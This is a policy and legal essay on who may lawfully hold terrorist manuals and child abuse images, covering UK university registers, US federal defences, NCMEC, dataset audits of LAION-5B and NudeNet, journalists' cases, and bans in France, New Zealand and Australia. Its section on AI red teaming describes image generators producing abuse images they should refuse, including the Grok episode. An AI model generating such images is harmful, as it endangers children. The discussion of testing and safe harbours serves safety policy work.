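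Universities UK revised the guidance after the 2019 changes to section 58. The later edition of *Oversight of security-sensitive research material in UK universities* says that researchers may be committing an offence if they do not confine the material to "purely academic research purposes". That is stricter than section 58, which does not require research to be the only purpose. It may be sensible advice for avoiding police attention, but a student could easily mistake it for the law.

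Several universities have adopted a version of the system. The University of Essex's *Security-sensitive research materials* requires researchers to register. It also cites government guidance on Prevent, the programme meant to stop people becoming terrorists. Under that guidance, ministers expect universities to have clear policies for such work. Durham University's *Policy on research involving terrorist or violent extremist materials* tells researchers to visit sensitive websites through the university's network, so that any enquiry reaches the university first. The University of Cambridge's *Security-sensitive research material* warns that the term has no legal definition and that the lawfulness of holding a document can depend on the circumstances. These policies don't show how many researchers register or whether an ethics officer's assurance has ever prevented an arrest.

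### Are researchers avoiding the subject?

Many people at Nottingham predicted that the arrests would frighten scholars away. Within a fortnight, 26 academics had signed a petition for academic freedom, and the lecturers' union warned that people would be too scared to study extremism. Three lecturers asked in Times Higher Education's *The Nottingham Two and the War on Terror* what would happen to a PhD student working on Arabic sources about the Iraq war. These critics were already angry with the university, and their predictions are not evidence of how many projects scholars abandoned.

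There are a few more concrete signs of deterrence. That summer, Sabir said he no longer knew what he could legitimately study for his PhD. He ended up writing it at another university, on British counter-terrorism policy instead of al-Qaeda. Thornton says that Nottingham's library at first refused to buy a new edition of the manual, but agreed when he insisted. Deterrence is hard to measure because a student who quietly chooses another topic leaves no record and would not be included in a survey of terrorism researchers.

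Registration could itself put people off. In May 2008, four years before the national guidance, Pupavac worried that the university would respond with rules that put material out of bounds. Sorell answered that a register covers projects that already have approval and does not judge their content. But a student still has to put her name on a list that the police may ask about, and she may reasonably wonder who else will see it.

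He also denied that the system would single out Muslims, arguing that it would apply to all research on terrorism and to military research. The rules would apply equally, but being on the list may still do more harm to a student who, like Sabir, already expects the police to stop him. Refusing to register is also risky. Universities UK acknowledges that once secure storage becomes common, an undeclared document will look more suspicious than it would with no system.

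Undergraduates and other people reading out of curiosity would not normally go through the ethics process. For them, Universities UK recommends warnings about extremist websites and suggests that universities might withdraw email privileges from anyone who ignores them. A doctoral student who needs 50 jihadist documents will probably find registration worth the trouble, but an undergraduate who wants to read one manual for an essay may well choose another topic, having been warned not to look and having no folder to store the manual in.

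## United States federal law: a short list of protected holders

Federal law has no research defence for possessing child abuse images, so a register like those at British universities would do little for an American who studies them. Terrorist manuals cause less difficulty because the United States has no general offence like section 58. Congress has protected a few kinds of holders of abuse images, mainly so that they can investigate, report or store them. Everyone else has only a narrow defence for people who come across one or two images and quickly get rid of them.

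### Fewer than three images

Two overlapping sections of title 18 of the US Code make it a crime to possess sexually explicit images of children. Section 2252 covers images of real children, and section 2252A covers a wider class that includes altered pictures of identifiable children and some computer-generated images. Possession is punishable by up to ten years in prison, or 20 if the image shows a child under 12, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2252A*.

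Section 2252(c), as printed in Justia's *2020 US Code* (2020), contains an affirmative defence, which a defendant ordinarily has to prove. It has five elements:

- The charge is possession.
- The defendant had fewer than three items.
- The defendant acted promptly and in good faith.
- The defendant did not keep any image or let anyone except a law enforcement agency see it.
- The defendant took reasonable steps to destroy every image, or reported the matter to a law enforcement agency and gave it access to every image.

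Section 2252A(d) has almost the same wording. The number three comes from an older version of the crime, which applied only to people with three or more items. In 1998 Congress lowered the threshold to one and added the defence for people who had one or two. The maximum sentence for a first offence was still five years in April 2000, when the Justice Department summarised the law. It has since doubled, but the defence has not widened.

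Section 2252 counts "matters" that contain an image, while section 2252A counts the images themselves, so a magazine with 40 photographs is one matter but 40 images. Federal appeals courts have disagreed about what a matter is on a computer. *United States v Lacy* (1997) held that it was the disk, and *United States v Vig* (1999) held that it was each image file. The *Lacy* reading is more generous to defendants but gives them little protection, because prosecutors can often charge the same conduct under section 2252A.

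An American criminology lecturer who downloaded one image to study it would fail most of these tests, because she means to keep the image and perhaps show it to a co-author. Destroying it promptly would leave her with nothing to study. If her project needs three images, she has no defence even if she deletes them within the hour.

She could also face a charge of receiving the image, since knowingly downloading a file can count as receipt. Receipt carries a minimum sentence of five years in prison, and the fewer-than-three defence does not apply to it. English law has a similar gap between possessing an image and making one. American courts have not created a research exception, and in *United States v Matthews* (2000) an appeals court refused to create an exception for a journalist.

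The American defence is wider than the English one in that it does not depend on how the image arrived. English law protects someone who promptly gets rid of an image only if they never asked for it. A man who searched for an abuse image and deleted it a minute later might therefore have a defence to possession in the United States. He would have to persuade the jury of his good faith, and prosecutors could still charge him with receipt.

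Section 1466A, a separate statute, covers obscene images of children, including drawings and cartoons. The text published by the government's printer (GPO, 2010) includes a parallel defence for people with fewer than three images. A scholar of obscene cartoons can plead legitimate reason in England, but in the United States she would have to get rid of the cartoons.

### Police, the clearing house and the platforms

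Neither possession section expressly exempts police officers, prosecutors or judges. Their authority to hold the images comes from their duty to investigate and try crimes, and other federal laws are written on the assumption that they have it. In *Position*, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the child-protection technology non-profit Thorn, list law enforcement as the only group in the United States that can lawfully view abuse images, train software on them and also generate new ones. Hotlines can view the images and train software on them but may not generate them.

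The American hotline is the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private non-profit that receives reports from the public and companies through its CyberTipline. The criminal code's contents list (GovInfo, 2022) includes one section limiting NCMEC's liability and another limiting that of online providers. NCMEC's protection covers its work on CyberTipline reports but not intentional or reckless misconduct. This protection is statutory, whereas the Internet Watch Foundation's rests only on an agreement with prosecutors and police.

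Online platforms must report apparent abuse images to NCMEC once they know about them, although federal law does not require them to search. They must also preserve the reported material as evidence, and until 2024 the required period was 90 days. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) cites research by Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, and her colleagues, which found that police struggled to pursue cases because the period was so short. The REPORT Act of 2024 extended it to a year. Platforms may keep the material longer if they do so to reduce online child exploitation.

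That purpose could plausibly include some work on detection software, but the boundary is unclear. Kale and colleagues write that companies may in certain cases train detectors on embeddings (lists of numbers summarising an image) taken from abuse images found on their own platforms. To work with the images themselves, a company would need to partner with the police or a hotline. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, told Mithani that this slows the work down. When one of Thorn's detection models performs badly, his team has to wait for a partner with lawful access to the images to report back.

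### The Safe Cloud Storage Act

A cloud company that stores the contents of a seized hard drive for the police also holds any prohibited images on it. The REPORT Act protected companies that store such material for NCMEC, but companies that store it for police had no equivalent protection. *Blackburn, Klobuchar Bill to Strengthen Investigation of Child Exploitation Passes Senate*, from Senator Blackburn's office, argued that they needed it just as much.

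The President signed H.R. 7834, the Safe Cloud Storage Act, on 2 December 2026, according to the White House's *Congressional Bills H.R. 2302, H.R. 2400, H.R. 5254, H.R. 7834* (2026). The House had passed it by voice vote and the Senate by unanimous consent.

The *Safe Cloud Storage Act*, the companion bill that the U.S. Senate passed in May, bars most civil claims and criminal charges against an "approved vendor" over its work for a police force or prosecutor. The vendor must encrypt the files, keep a list of employees who have had access to them and undergo an independent security audit every year. It may open the images only with the agency's consent, and only for maintenance, technical help or processing with forensic tools. The files must stay in the United States unless the agency agrees to send them abroad for an investigation.

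Bureaucracy Times' *The Safe Cloud Storage Act's “Approved Vendors” Are Approved by Nobody* (2026) objects that no agency certifies these vendors. A company qualifies by signing a contract with an agency and meeting the security rules. It must also send the Justice Department a letter within 30 days, but the department does not have to approve anything.

The lack of certification is a risk for the company as well as for the children in the images. Under the Senate text, a vendor that breaks the security rules no longer fits the definition of an approved vendor, and one that is merely negligent can lose its immunity. A company might not find out that it was unprotected until a court examined its security. British police can avoid this problem under the section 46 memorandum by giving written authority in advance.

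A university also could not use the Act to build a research archive. It would first need a contract with a police force to store the images, and it would lose its immunity if it used them for anything unrelated to that contract.

### Defence experts must go to the evidence

Before 2006, federal judges could order prosecutors to give a defence expert copies of the images, as a judge in California did in *United States v Hill* (2004). Congress ended this in most cases with the Adam Walsh Child Protection and Safety Act, which added section 3509(m) to title 18. The images must now stay in the custody of the government or the court, and a judge must refuse a defence request for copies as long as the government makes the images "reasonably available". This means giving the defendant, his lawyer and his proposed experts ample opportunity to examine them at a government facility.

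An American expert could not normally take a copy away from the police station, as Jim Bates did, and would have to do all the work there. This sensibly limits the number of copies, and an expert can easily check in a government office whether 50 pictures show adults. The restriction is harder on an expert who needs weeks of private access and specialised equipment to examine a whole disk.

A judge can still order a copy if access is inadequate. In *United States v Knellinger* (2007), a federal judge in Virginia did so after hearing evidence that working in a government building would be difficult and expensive for defence experts. Access might also be inadequate in a room where police could overhear the defendant, like the one prosecutors offered in *Crown Prosecution Service v LR*.

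Since 2018, victims and their lawyers and experts have had a similar right to inspect images of the victim. They may not take copies either.

These rules cover existing evidence. An expert who makes a new image for the court runs a different risk, as Dean Boland discovered. Boland, an Ohio lawyer and technology expert, testified for people accused of possessing abuse images. He wanted to show that a viewer could not reliably tell real images from digitally altered ones, and so might not have known that an image showed a real child. In 2004 he bought ordinary stock photographs of two girls, edited them into sexual images and displayed them in court.

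The FBI searched his home the following year. He avoided prosecution by reaching an agreement with the government and publishing an apology. The girls' families then sued him under federal laws that let victims of these crimes claim damages. A trial judge ruled for Boland, but a federal appeals court revived the case in 2011. In *Doe v Boland* (2012) the same court upheld an award of $300,000, or $150,000 for each girl.

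The court found no exception for exhibits made to help a defendant. It also rejected Boland's free speech argument, partly because he could have used harmless pictures or images of adults, instead of sexual images of real children, to show that editing can fool people. That reasoning is persuasive on the facts, but the ruling is more worrying for an expert who can prove a point only with a prohibited image, since a good purpose and a small courtroom audience did not protect Boland.

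The position of the main groups is now roughly as follows.

| Holder | What federal law lets it do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Police and prosecutors | Seize, keep and examine images | They must be doing their official work |
| NCMEC and its storage vendors | Receive, review or store reported images | Misconduct can end the protection |
| Cloud vendors working for police | Store and process evidence | They need a contract and must follow security rules |
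| Online platforms | Report images and preserve them for a year or more | They may use them only to report or combat exploitation |
| Defence lawyers and experts | Examine images at a government facility | They normally cannot take copies |
| Academics and the general public | Nothing beyond the fewer-than-three defence | They must promptly give up every image |

### Searching LAION-5B without looking at the images

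American researchers can still study abuse images if someone else views them. The best-known example is *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), by David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory. He examined LAION-5B, a dataset published by a German non-profit. Developers had used it to train image generators, including versions of Stable Diffusion.

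LAION-5B contained links to more than five billion pictures on the web, with a caption for each, but not the pictures themselves, so Thiel could study the list without downloading them. He used LAION's existing safety scores to pick out the links most likely to lead to sexual content.

Thiel then submitted links to services such as PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that compares a picture's hash with those of known abuse images. He could therefore learn whether a picture matched without opening it. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity that runs Canada's hotline and can lawfully examine such images, checked suspected cases where it could. Thiel also reported the matches to NCMEC.

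Thiel found 3,226 suspected abuse images, and outside bodies confirmed 1,008 of them. The larger figure is about one in every 1.8 million links in the dataset. The true number was probably higher, because he did not check every link, many had stopped working, and hash matching finds only images that somebody has already identified.

LAION took the dataset offline. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, from which it had removed 2,236 links using lists from Stanford, the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation.

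The study also created a legal problem for laboratories that had downloaded the pictures. Possession is a crime only if it is knowing, and a laboratory with billions of files would not previously have known that a thousand of them were abuse images. After Thiel's paper, its staff had good reason to think they had such images. The fewer-than-three defence would not help, even if they deleted everything immediately. They would have to argue that they had never knowingly possessed the images, or trust prosecutors not to punish them for deleting them.

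### What researchers did not know about NudeNet

The same thing happened on a smaller scale with NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers used to build software for detecting nudity. It had been available for download since 2019. In October 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection announced that it had found about 680 images in the collection that it knew or suspected to be child sexual abuse material. More than 120 of these images showed victims whom the authorities had already identified or knew about.

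The centre found over 250 academic works that cited or used NudeNet. It looked more closely at 50 of the projects. Thirteen had used the images, and 29 had used the detection software built from them. Someone who downloads only the software does not receive the images. Academic Torrents, which distributed the collection, removed it after the centre contacted the site.

Mark Russo, an independent developer building his own nudity detector, was among those who had downloaded the images. The news site 404 Media reported in December 2025 that Google suspended his account after he uploaded the collection to his cloud storage. Google's software had correctly recognised abuse images in the collection, but Russo had not known they were there. He reported the dataset, which led to the Canadian centre's investigation. Google restored his account after the journalists asked about it.

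Russo's experience shows how an honest researcher can get into trouble without any court involvement. Checking the collection against known hashes before he downloaded it might have prevented this. But Kale and colleagues list hashes as something AI developers can obtain and the general public cannot, so a person working alone may have no good way to run that check. The organisation that published the collection could more easily have arranged the check once for everyone who later used it.

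### When a test of an AI model succeeds

Hash matching can show that a training set contains child abuse images, but not whether a finished model will create new ones. Companies test for that by red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave as an attacker would. The company can study most kinds of harmful output that these tests produce and work to prevent them, but a successful test for child abuse images may produce something that is illegal to possess.

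Suppose a tester at an AI company asks its image generator for something it should refuse, and it returns a realistic abuse image. If she deletes the image immediately, she might have a defence to a possession charge, although prosecutors could question whether someone who asked for the image acted in good faith. She could not show it to the engineers who have to fix the fault, because the defence requires her to keep it from everyone except law enforcement. She would also lose the defence if she got three images before stopping. Even if the defence applied, it would not protect her from a charge of producing an obscene image.

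PolicyRisk notes that a person charged under section 2252A can also avoid conviction if the image was not made from real minors. But that defence does not cover altered images of an identifiable child, and a tester may not know whether a generated face belongs to someone in the training data. The child obscenity statute does not require a real child.

The Constitution may limit that statute. In *United States v Anderegg*, a federal judge in Wisconsin ruled in February 2025 that the government could not prosecute a man for privately possessing obscene AI-generated images at home, though he let the charge of producing them proceed. The government appealed. Even a final ruling in the defendant's favour would probably not help testers in a company's laboratory much, because it would concern private possession at home.

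Kale and colleagues say that directly prompting a model for such images is illegal in the United States, and that developers therefore test harmless substitutes or avoid the subject. The Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, written for technology companies, advises that tests should reflect how bad actors behave but stay within the law. A company often cannot fully reproduce that behavior without breaking the law.

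Researchers can still learn from harmless substitutes. Kale and colleagues trained image generators on separate pictures of blonde people and people wearing glasses. The models could then produce blonde people wearing glasses, although the training data contained no examples. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani that, in preliminary results, a model could still generate a child wearing glasses after its developers had filtered out about 94% of pictures of children.

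These experiments suggest that removing abuse images from the training data may not be enough to make a model safe. They cannot show whether a particular company's safeguards work, which is what that company most needs to know.

Law enforcement agencies could run the direct tests because the law allows them to generate the images, but Kale and colleagues think they may lack the money or expertise. NCMEC has experts on the material but no authority to generate it.

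### Pfefferkorn's case for a safe harbour

Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a short, narrow law that would let AI companies test their models for this purpose without fear of prosecution. She argues that tens of millions of people use the major companies' models and that everyone benefits if those models are safer. She told Mithani that testers look for weaknesses "with one hand tied behind their backs", while offenders do not hold back.

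Offenders can also easily get the tools. Pfefferkorn wrote in a 2024 legal paper that people could easily generate new explicit images with consumer-grade hardware. A ban on testing does not stop someone from running an altered model at home, but a safe harbour for major companies would not make that model safer either.

Her evidence that the law deters testing comes largely from a 2025 Stanford report she wrote with Shelby Grossman and Sunny Liu, based on interviews with people in technology companies, law enforcement and other fields. Kale and colleagues cite its finding that some developers avoid direct testing entirely. Rust-Smith similarly told Mithani that Thorn would do more red teaming or research on particular models if it knew which parts were legally risky.

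This is reasonable evidence that the problem exists, but it does not show how common the problem is. Companies seldom discuss such tests in public, and they would benefit from immunity. Some do run them. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mithani that its in-house experts red team for child sexual exploitation material, but the company did not explain how they stay within the law.

After a public scandal in January 2026 over sexualised images generated by the chatbot Grok, Pfefferkorn wrote an article in *The New York Times* calling for immediate congressional hearings on a safe harbour, according to Stanford HAI's *Riana Pfefferkorn*. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* agreed that the law should change but doubted that Grok's developer, xAI, had much interest in making its model safer. Permission to test does not make a company test, so Congress might need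 to combine the immunity with a duty to test.

A more serious worry is that offenders would pretend to be safety testers. To prevent this, Pfefferkorn proposes protecting only people whom a particular company employs or has under contract. This would exclude someone who claimed after being arrested that he had been doing research at home. It would also exclude an independent academic who wanted to check a company's claims without its permission, unless Congress created a separate exemption. How well the contract requirement kept offenders out would depend on how carefully companies checked people before signing contracts with them.

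Pfefferkorn also described to Mithani a feeling in Congress that "Big Tech ought to be punished, not helped". That feeling makes a bill harder to pass, though it seems a poor reason to leave a model untested if the result is more abuse images.

The strongest reason for caution is the possible harm to children. A test image may resemble a real child, as Boland's exhibits did, and the tester's good intentions do not help that child. Viewing the images can also traumatise the testers. A law could reduce these risks by requiring companies to limit the number of images, restrict who sees them and destroy them quickly. It could not remove the risks completely, so the proposal makes most sense for tests that cannot be done with harmless substitutes.

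The Justice Department could act without waiting for Congress by publishing a "comfort letter" promising not to prosecute such testing. It did something similar in 2022, when it told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal anti-hacking law. An executive order could have a similar effect, but a later administration could withdraw either one. President Trump revoked President Biden's orders on AI within days of taking office. The department could also make private agreements with individual companies, though Pfefferkorn pointed out that this would not work well for a whole industry.

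*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) recognises that an AI company can promise not to sue people who test its models, but cannot protect them from criminal charges.

### Arkansas, Congress and OpenAI's blueprint

Arkansas's law on possessing child sexual abuse material has an exception for adversarial testing. The exception protects testers from state prosecution, but no state can waive federal law. Federal possession law applies when an image has a connection with interstate commerce, and an image that has travelled over the internet almost always has one. A tester could therefore comply with Arkansas law and still commit a federal crime.

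By August 2025, 45 states had laws on AI-generated or computer-edited abuse material, according to a count by the campaign group Enough Abuse cited in OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026). A company with testers in five states would also have to check the law in each of them.

Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced the PROACTIV AI Data Act in July 2025. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidance on finding and removing abuse images from training data, and would limit the liability of developers who screened their datasets. That could help a laboratory that downloads a dataset containing such images, as some did with LAION-5B. It would help red teams much less, because their problem is the images that a finished model produces.

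In its April 2026 blueprint, OpenAI asked states to create a safe harbour for good-faith efforts to detect and report abuse, preserve evidence, and carry out safety research and red teaming. It also asked for clear federal protection for good-faith red teaming of image generators, in co-operation with the Justice Department. Both protections would benefit OpenAI and any other developer that wants to test its models properly.

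The blueprint is vague on the hardest point, which is what conduct the safe harbour would protect. OpenAI says that it should not protect "negligent, reckless, or unlawful conduct", but testers need it because their conduct might otherwise be unlawful. A workable law would have to specify which acts it permits, who may perform them and what must happen to the images afterwards.

OpenAI also asks states to make clear that attempting to generate an abuse image is a crime even if the model refuses. This is sensible for offenders, who should not escape liability because a company's safeguards worked. But a test could also count as an attempt even if the model refused, so a state that adopted this rule without the safe harbour would leave testers at greater legal risk than before.

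The Safe Cloud Storage Act shows that Congress will give companies immunity when they hold the images on behalf of the police. Immunity for an AI company testing its own product is harder to justify, because the company could act without anyone outside knowing what it was doing. Kale and colleagues suggest a compromise in which vetted institutions would carry out limited tests in secure conditions. Britain's 2026 Act similarly allows ministers to authorise testers. An American version could cover university laboratories as well as companies, provided that someone vetted them first.

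## Journalists who hold prohibited material

Journalists sometimes need to see banned files to report on them. American federal law makes no exception for this if the files are child sexual abuse images, and the reporter Lawrence Matthews went to prison for trading them.

### *United States v Matthews*

Matthews had worked in broadcasting for more than 25 years, mostly at radio stations around Washington, and had won a Peabody Award for a documentary about Vietnam veterans. In 1995 he made a three-part radio series about child abuse images on the internet. While researching it, he told the FBI about a woman he had come across online who was offering her two children for prostitution.

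He then left the station and, by his own account, went on investigating as a freelancer. He wanted to know whether child prostitution was real or only talk and how the authorities policed abuse images online, and thought he could sell a story about it. Between July and December 1996, the FBI documented about 160 abuse images that he had sent or received. He said that traders would not talk to him until he sent them images to show he was not working for the police, according to the Fourth Circuit's *United States of America v. Lawrence Charles Matthews* (2000).

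He had little to support this account. FBI agents who searched his home that December found working papers on other subjects but no notes on this one. He said he had given seven or eight pages of notes to a former lawyer, but he could not produce them. When he met an FBI agent in September to discuss his earlier tip, he did not mention that he was trading images.

Prosecutors charged Matthews with 15 counts of sending or receiving the images. He argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech and a free press gave him a defence if he had acted only as a journalist, and he wanted a jury to decide whether he had. The trial judge, Alexander Williams, did not allow the defence. He said Matthews could have studied the number of prosecutions, read trial records and watched trials, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *First Amendment defense not allowed in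 pornography prosecution*.

Matthews replied that he could not rely on the police for a story about their own performance. Williams accepted the general point but did not see how a reporter would expose official misconduct by trading images himself. His answer is good for reporting on the police but weaker for reporting on the traders, because trial records describe only the traders who were caught.

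Matthews pleaded guilty to one count of receiving and one of transmitting, but kept the right to appeal. At the sentencing hearing, other journalists testified that he had researched this story in the same way as his earlier ones. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *First Amendment defense disallowed in porn case* (2000), Williams still found that Matthews had not shown he was researching an article, and sentenced him to 18 months in prison. Williams would have given a lighter sentence if he had believed that Matthews traded the images solely for a story.

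The Fourth Circuit appeals court assumed that Matthews was telling the truth but still ruled against him. It relied on *New York v Ferber* (1982), in which the Supreme Court let states ban the distribution of child abuse images even if they are not legally obscene. American obscenity law exempts sexual material about adults if the work as a whole has serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The appeals court reasoned that such value can make up for offending an unwilling viewer but does not reduce the harm to an abused child.

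Matthews's best authority was Justice Stevens, who had written in *Ferber* that showing such images to a legislative committee or a group of research scientists could not be a crime. No other justice had joined him, and the Fourth Circuit found no case holding that a good use of the images made them legal. It also noted that, after *Ferber*, Congress had considered but not adopted a defence for material of serious value. The Justice Department had warned that the defence would invite people to distribute abuse images in a "conviction-proof medium".

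This reasoning is convincing for the images Matthews sent, since each gave another trader something he presumably wanted. It is harsher when applied to a reporter who only receives an image to check a tip, but the court did not distinguish between sending and receiving.

The court left open the possibility of a narrow First Amendment defence for pictures that do not threaten the harms described in *Ferber*, such as clinical photographs in a medical textbook. Its ruling binds federal trial courts only in Maryland and a few nearby states. Judges elsewhere had been more generous in the 1990s, when one in New York was prepared to hear a psychiatrist's research defence and another in Washington State allowed an academic to raise one. The court's reasoning depends on harm to children, so it does not settle whether a reporter may lawfully hold an AI-generated image that shows no real child.

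### Bernie Ward's book

Bernie Ward, a San Francisco radio talk show host, sought a free speech defense in 2008 after prosecutors accused him of receiving and distributing child abuse images in December 2004 and January 2005. He said he was researching a book, which his lawyer said was about hypocrisy, and had meant to destroy the images when he finished. Prosecutors replied that if he could use this defense, every defendant would "suddenly become a legitimate researcher" with a blog, according to CBS 5's *Ward Seeks Free Speech Defense in Child Porn Case* (2008).

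Ward pleaded guilty to one count of distribution on 8 May, five weeks before a scheduled hearing on his argument, so the judge seems never to have ruled on it. He admitted sending between 15 and 150 images to other people. The judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and supervision for life, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Talk Radio Host Sentenced to 87 Months in Prison* (2008). The law professor Jonathan Turley noted in *Liberal Talk Show Host Bernie Ward Admits to Distribution of Child Pornography* (2008) that transcripts of Ward's conversations contained fantasies about children and nothing connected with research.

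The prosecutors' worry about bloggers was reasonable, but it is an argument about evidence. A jury that read the transcripts would probably have rejected Ward's account anyway. *Matthews* is the harder ruling to defend because it would keep true accounts from the jury as well as false ones.

### Britain relies on prosecutors

British law names journalism as a reasonable excuse for holding a terrorism document, but it has no equivalent provision for child abuse images. Opening an image file can count as making the image, and a legitimate reason is no defence to that offence. A reporter who opens such a file therefore depends largely on prosecutors' view of the public interest.

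The Director of Public Prosecutions published guidelines on media cases in September 2012. In *Prosecuting the Media*, the barristers Bailin and Craven (2012) credited the guidelines with making prosecutors' use of discretion more structured and foreseeable. The current version, the CPS's *Media* guidelines, starts with a warning that journalists have no special status under the criminal law and that nobody can have immunity in advance.

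Prosecutors first check whether there is enough evidence to convict. If there is, they ask whether the public interest served by the journalist's conduct outweighs its "overall criminality", in three steps:

- They assess the public interest. Conduct may serve it by exposing a crime, a breach of a legal duty, a miscarriage of justice or an attempt to conceal any of these, or by contributing to an important public debate.
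- They assess the criminality. They consider the effect on victims and whether any victim was under 18, whether the conduct was repeated or corrupt, what the suspect's motive was, and whether she could have served the same public interest by lawful means.
- They weigh the two. They do not count up factors, because a single one can outweigh several others.

If the public interest is greater, prosecution is less likely, but the guidelines do not rule it out. A specialist CPS division handles every such case, and the Director must be told about it.

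The CPS evidently wrote these guidelines with other crimes in mind. Its list of the offences journalists are most likely to commit includes bribery, computer hacking and breaches of official secrecy, but nothing on abuse images or terrorism documents. The list is not exhaustive, so prosecutors can still apply the test to a reporter who holds an abuse image. She would start at a disadvantage, because the victim is a child and prosecutors give considerable weight to the effect on victims.

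Suppose a reporter hears that the police have ignored complaints about a website carrying abuse images. She opens one page to check and reports the site that afternoon. She may have exposed a crime and an official failure. She could have sent the address to the Internet Watch Foundation without looking, but her decision to look counts against her less if other people had already complained without result. Prosecutors would probably not charge her. They would be much less sympathetic if she saved 60 images for her files, since no newspaper could print them and one look had confirmed the story.

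### France strikes down the same offence twice

In June 2016 France made it a crime to habitually visit websites that incited or glorified terrorism and showed people being killed, with a penalty of up to two years in prison and a €30,000 fine. The offence concerned reading such sites rather than possessing files, but legislators still had to decide how to treat people who read them for their work.

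The French offence of habitually visiting websites that promote terrorism exempted anyone who visited them in good faith, in the normal course of a profession that informs the public, for scientific research or to gather evidence for a court. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French statutes, struck the offence down in February 2017. Its decision, *M. David P*, gives two main reasons. The authorities already had many powers to monitor these sites and to arrest readers whose behaviour revealed a terrorist intention. The offence also punished people for reading, whatever they intended, unless an exemption applied. The good-faith exemption might have protected ordinary readers, but the parliamentary debates did not make its meaning clear.

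Parliament passed a new version 18 days later. A reader now committed the offence only if he also showed that he shared the site's ideology, and anyone with a "legitimate reason" was exempt. The law again gave journalists and researchers as examples, along with people who reported a site to the authorities.

The same man challenged the new version and won again that December. The Constitutional Council held in *Decision no. 2017-682 QPC of 15 December 2017* (2017) that sharing an ideology does not prove an intention to commit terrorism. It also could not tell whom the new exemption protected, because the offence applied only to readers who shared the ideology, and such a reader was unlikely to fit any of the examples of a legitimate reason. Gogorza and de Lamy (2018), in *La seconde mort constitutionnelle du délit de consultation habituelle de sites terroristes*, attributed the second defeat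 to the same faults as the first, since the offence was still neither necessary nor proportionate.

Both versions of the offence allowed journalists to read the sites, and the Council did not fault that protection in either decision. It still struck down both versions because it was concerned with everyone else who uses the internet to look for information. A legislature therefore cannot rely on a press exemption to save a ban that is too broad for the general public. Britain's offence is narrower because it covers only information of practical use to a terrorist.

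### New Zealand issues permits

On 15 March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch. He posted a 74-page manifesto online minutes before the attack and livestreamed the killings. The Classification Office, New Zealand's censor, banned the video within days and the manifesto on 23 March, which made it a crime to possess either.

In its *Notice of Decision Under Section 38(1)* (2019), the Classification Office accepted that the manifesto could be valuable to researchers, analysts and reporters. It considered letting them have it without individual permission, but decided against this because it had banned similar terrorist publications outright, and because a partial ban might create uncertainty and protect the public less. Anyone with a legitimate interest would have to ask the Chief Censor for an exemption under section 44 of the country's censorship Act.

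Applicants explain why they need the publication and pay NZ$102.20, which is not refunded if the Chief Censor refuses, according to the Classification Office's *Applying for an exemption to access a restricted publication*. Schools use the same procedure to show restricted films to younger pupils. In response to an information request, the Classification Office (2022) reported that it granted 63 exemptions and refused two between January 2017 and early February 2022. Forty-seven of the exemptions granted were for the manifesto.

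| Purpose of the permit | Number covering the manifesto |
|---|---|
| Academic research | 27 |
| Media reporting | 6 |
| Books and documentaries | 4 |
| Court and coroner's proceedings | 3 |
| Challenging the ban | 2 |
| Blog reporting | 1 |
| Other professional work, advice and law reform | 4 |

Four of the six media permits also covered the video. Most permits lasted a year, and many holders got an extension. Holders usually had to keep the manifesto on a password-protected device, often in a locked drawer or cabinet, make no further copies and delete it by the expiry date. One news organisation had to name its video file "Shooting – do not use" and get approval from both its head of news and its chief executive before using any of it. Another could let employees see the files only if they first applied to the editorial director. A student had to leave the video in a supervisor's office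 and watch it there.

The first media permits came on 3 April, 11 days after the manifesto was banned, and until then newsrooms had no legal way to keep a copy. Scoop's *Censor* (2019) reproduced statements by the Chief Censor, David Shanks, who told people to destroy their copies. He said that repeating excerpts already published in the media might not break the law, and that he expected enforcement to concentrate on people spreading the video maliciously. These assurances probably reassured people who had seen the video by accident, but a news editor could not safely rely on them as permission to keep a copy.

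Graeme Edgeler, a barrister, argued that the ban on the manifesto should have exempted journalists who answer to the Media Council or the Broadcasting Standards Authority, which handle complaints about the press and broadcasters. The media lawyer Steven Price, in *Censor right, but for the wrong reasons* (2019), thought the law did not allow such an exemption. The Act requires an outright ban on anything that promotes extreme violence, and in his view the manifesto plainly did. If he was wrong about that, he said, he agreed with Edgeler that the ban was too wide. New Zealand's review board upheld the ban that August, according to RNZ's *Accused shooter's manifesto 'crosses the line'* (2019).

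### Australia protects professional reporting

Australia has written its exemptions into the law that creates the offence. Since January 2024, its Criminal Code has made it a crime to possess violent extremist material obtained online, punishable by up to five years in prison. One defence covers material that relates to a news or current affairs report, provided that the report is in the public interest and is made by someone "working in a professional capacity as a journalist".

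A separate defence covers conduct that is necessary for, or assists, scientific, medical, academic or historical research, if the conduct is reasonable for that purpose. A researcher does not have to hold a particular job. The accused bears only an evidential burden for both defences.

### A freelancer, a blogger and a leaked file

Suppose a country has banned a terrorist's manifesto. A freelance reporter with no commission wants a copy, and so does an unpaid blogger who writes about extremism. The editor of a daily newspaper already has one because the attacker emailed it to her.

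Under an Australian-style defence, the freelancer is reasonably safe if she makes her living from reporting. She should keep notes and write to an editor about the story early on, since Matthews had almost nothing on paper to show that his story existed. The blogger would struggle to show that he works in a professional capacity, even if he knows more about the subject than she does. The defence covers the newspaper from the moment the email arrives, as long as the newspaper is preparing a report. If the editor decides not to run one, she will find it harder to explain why she still has the file.

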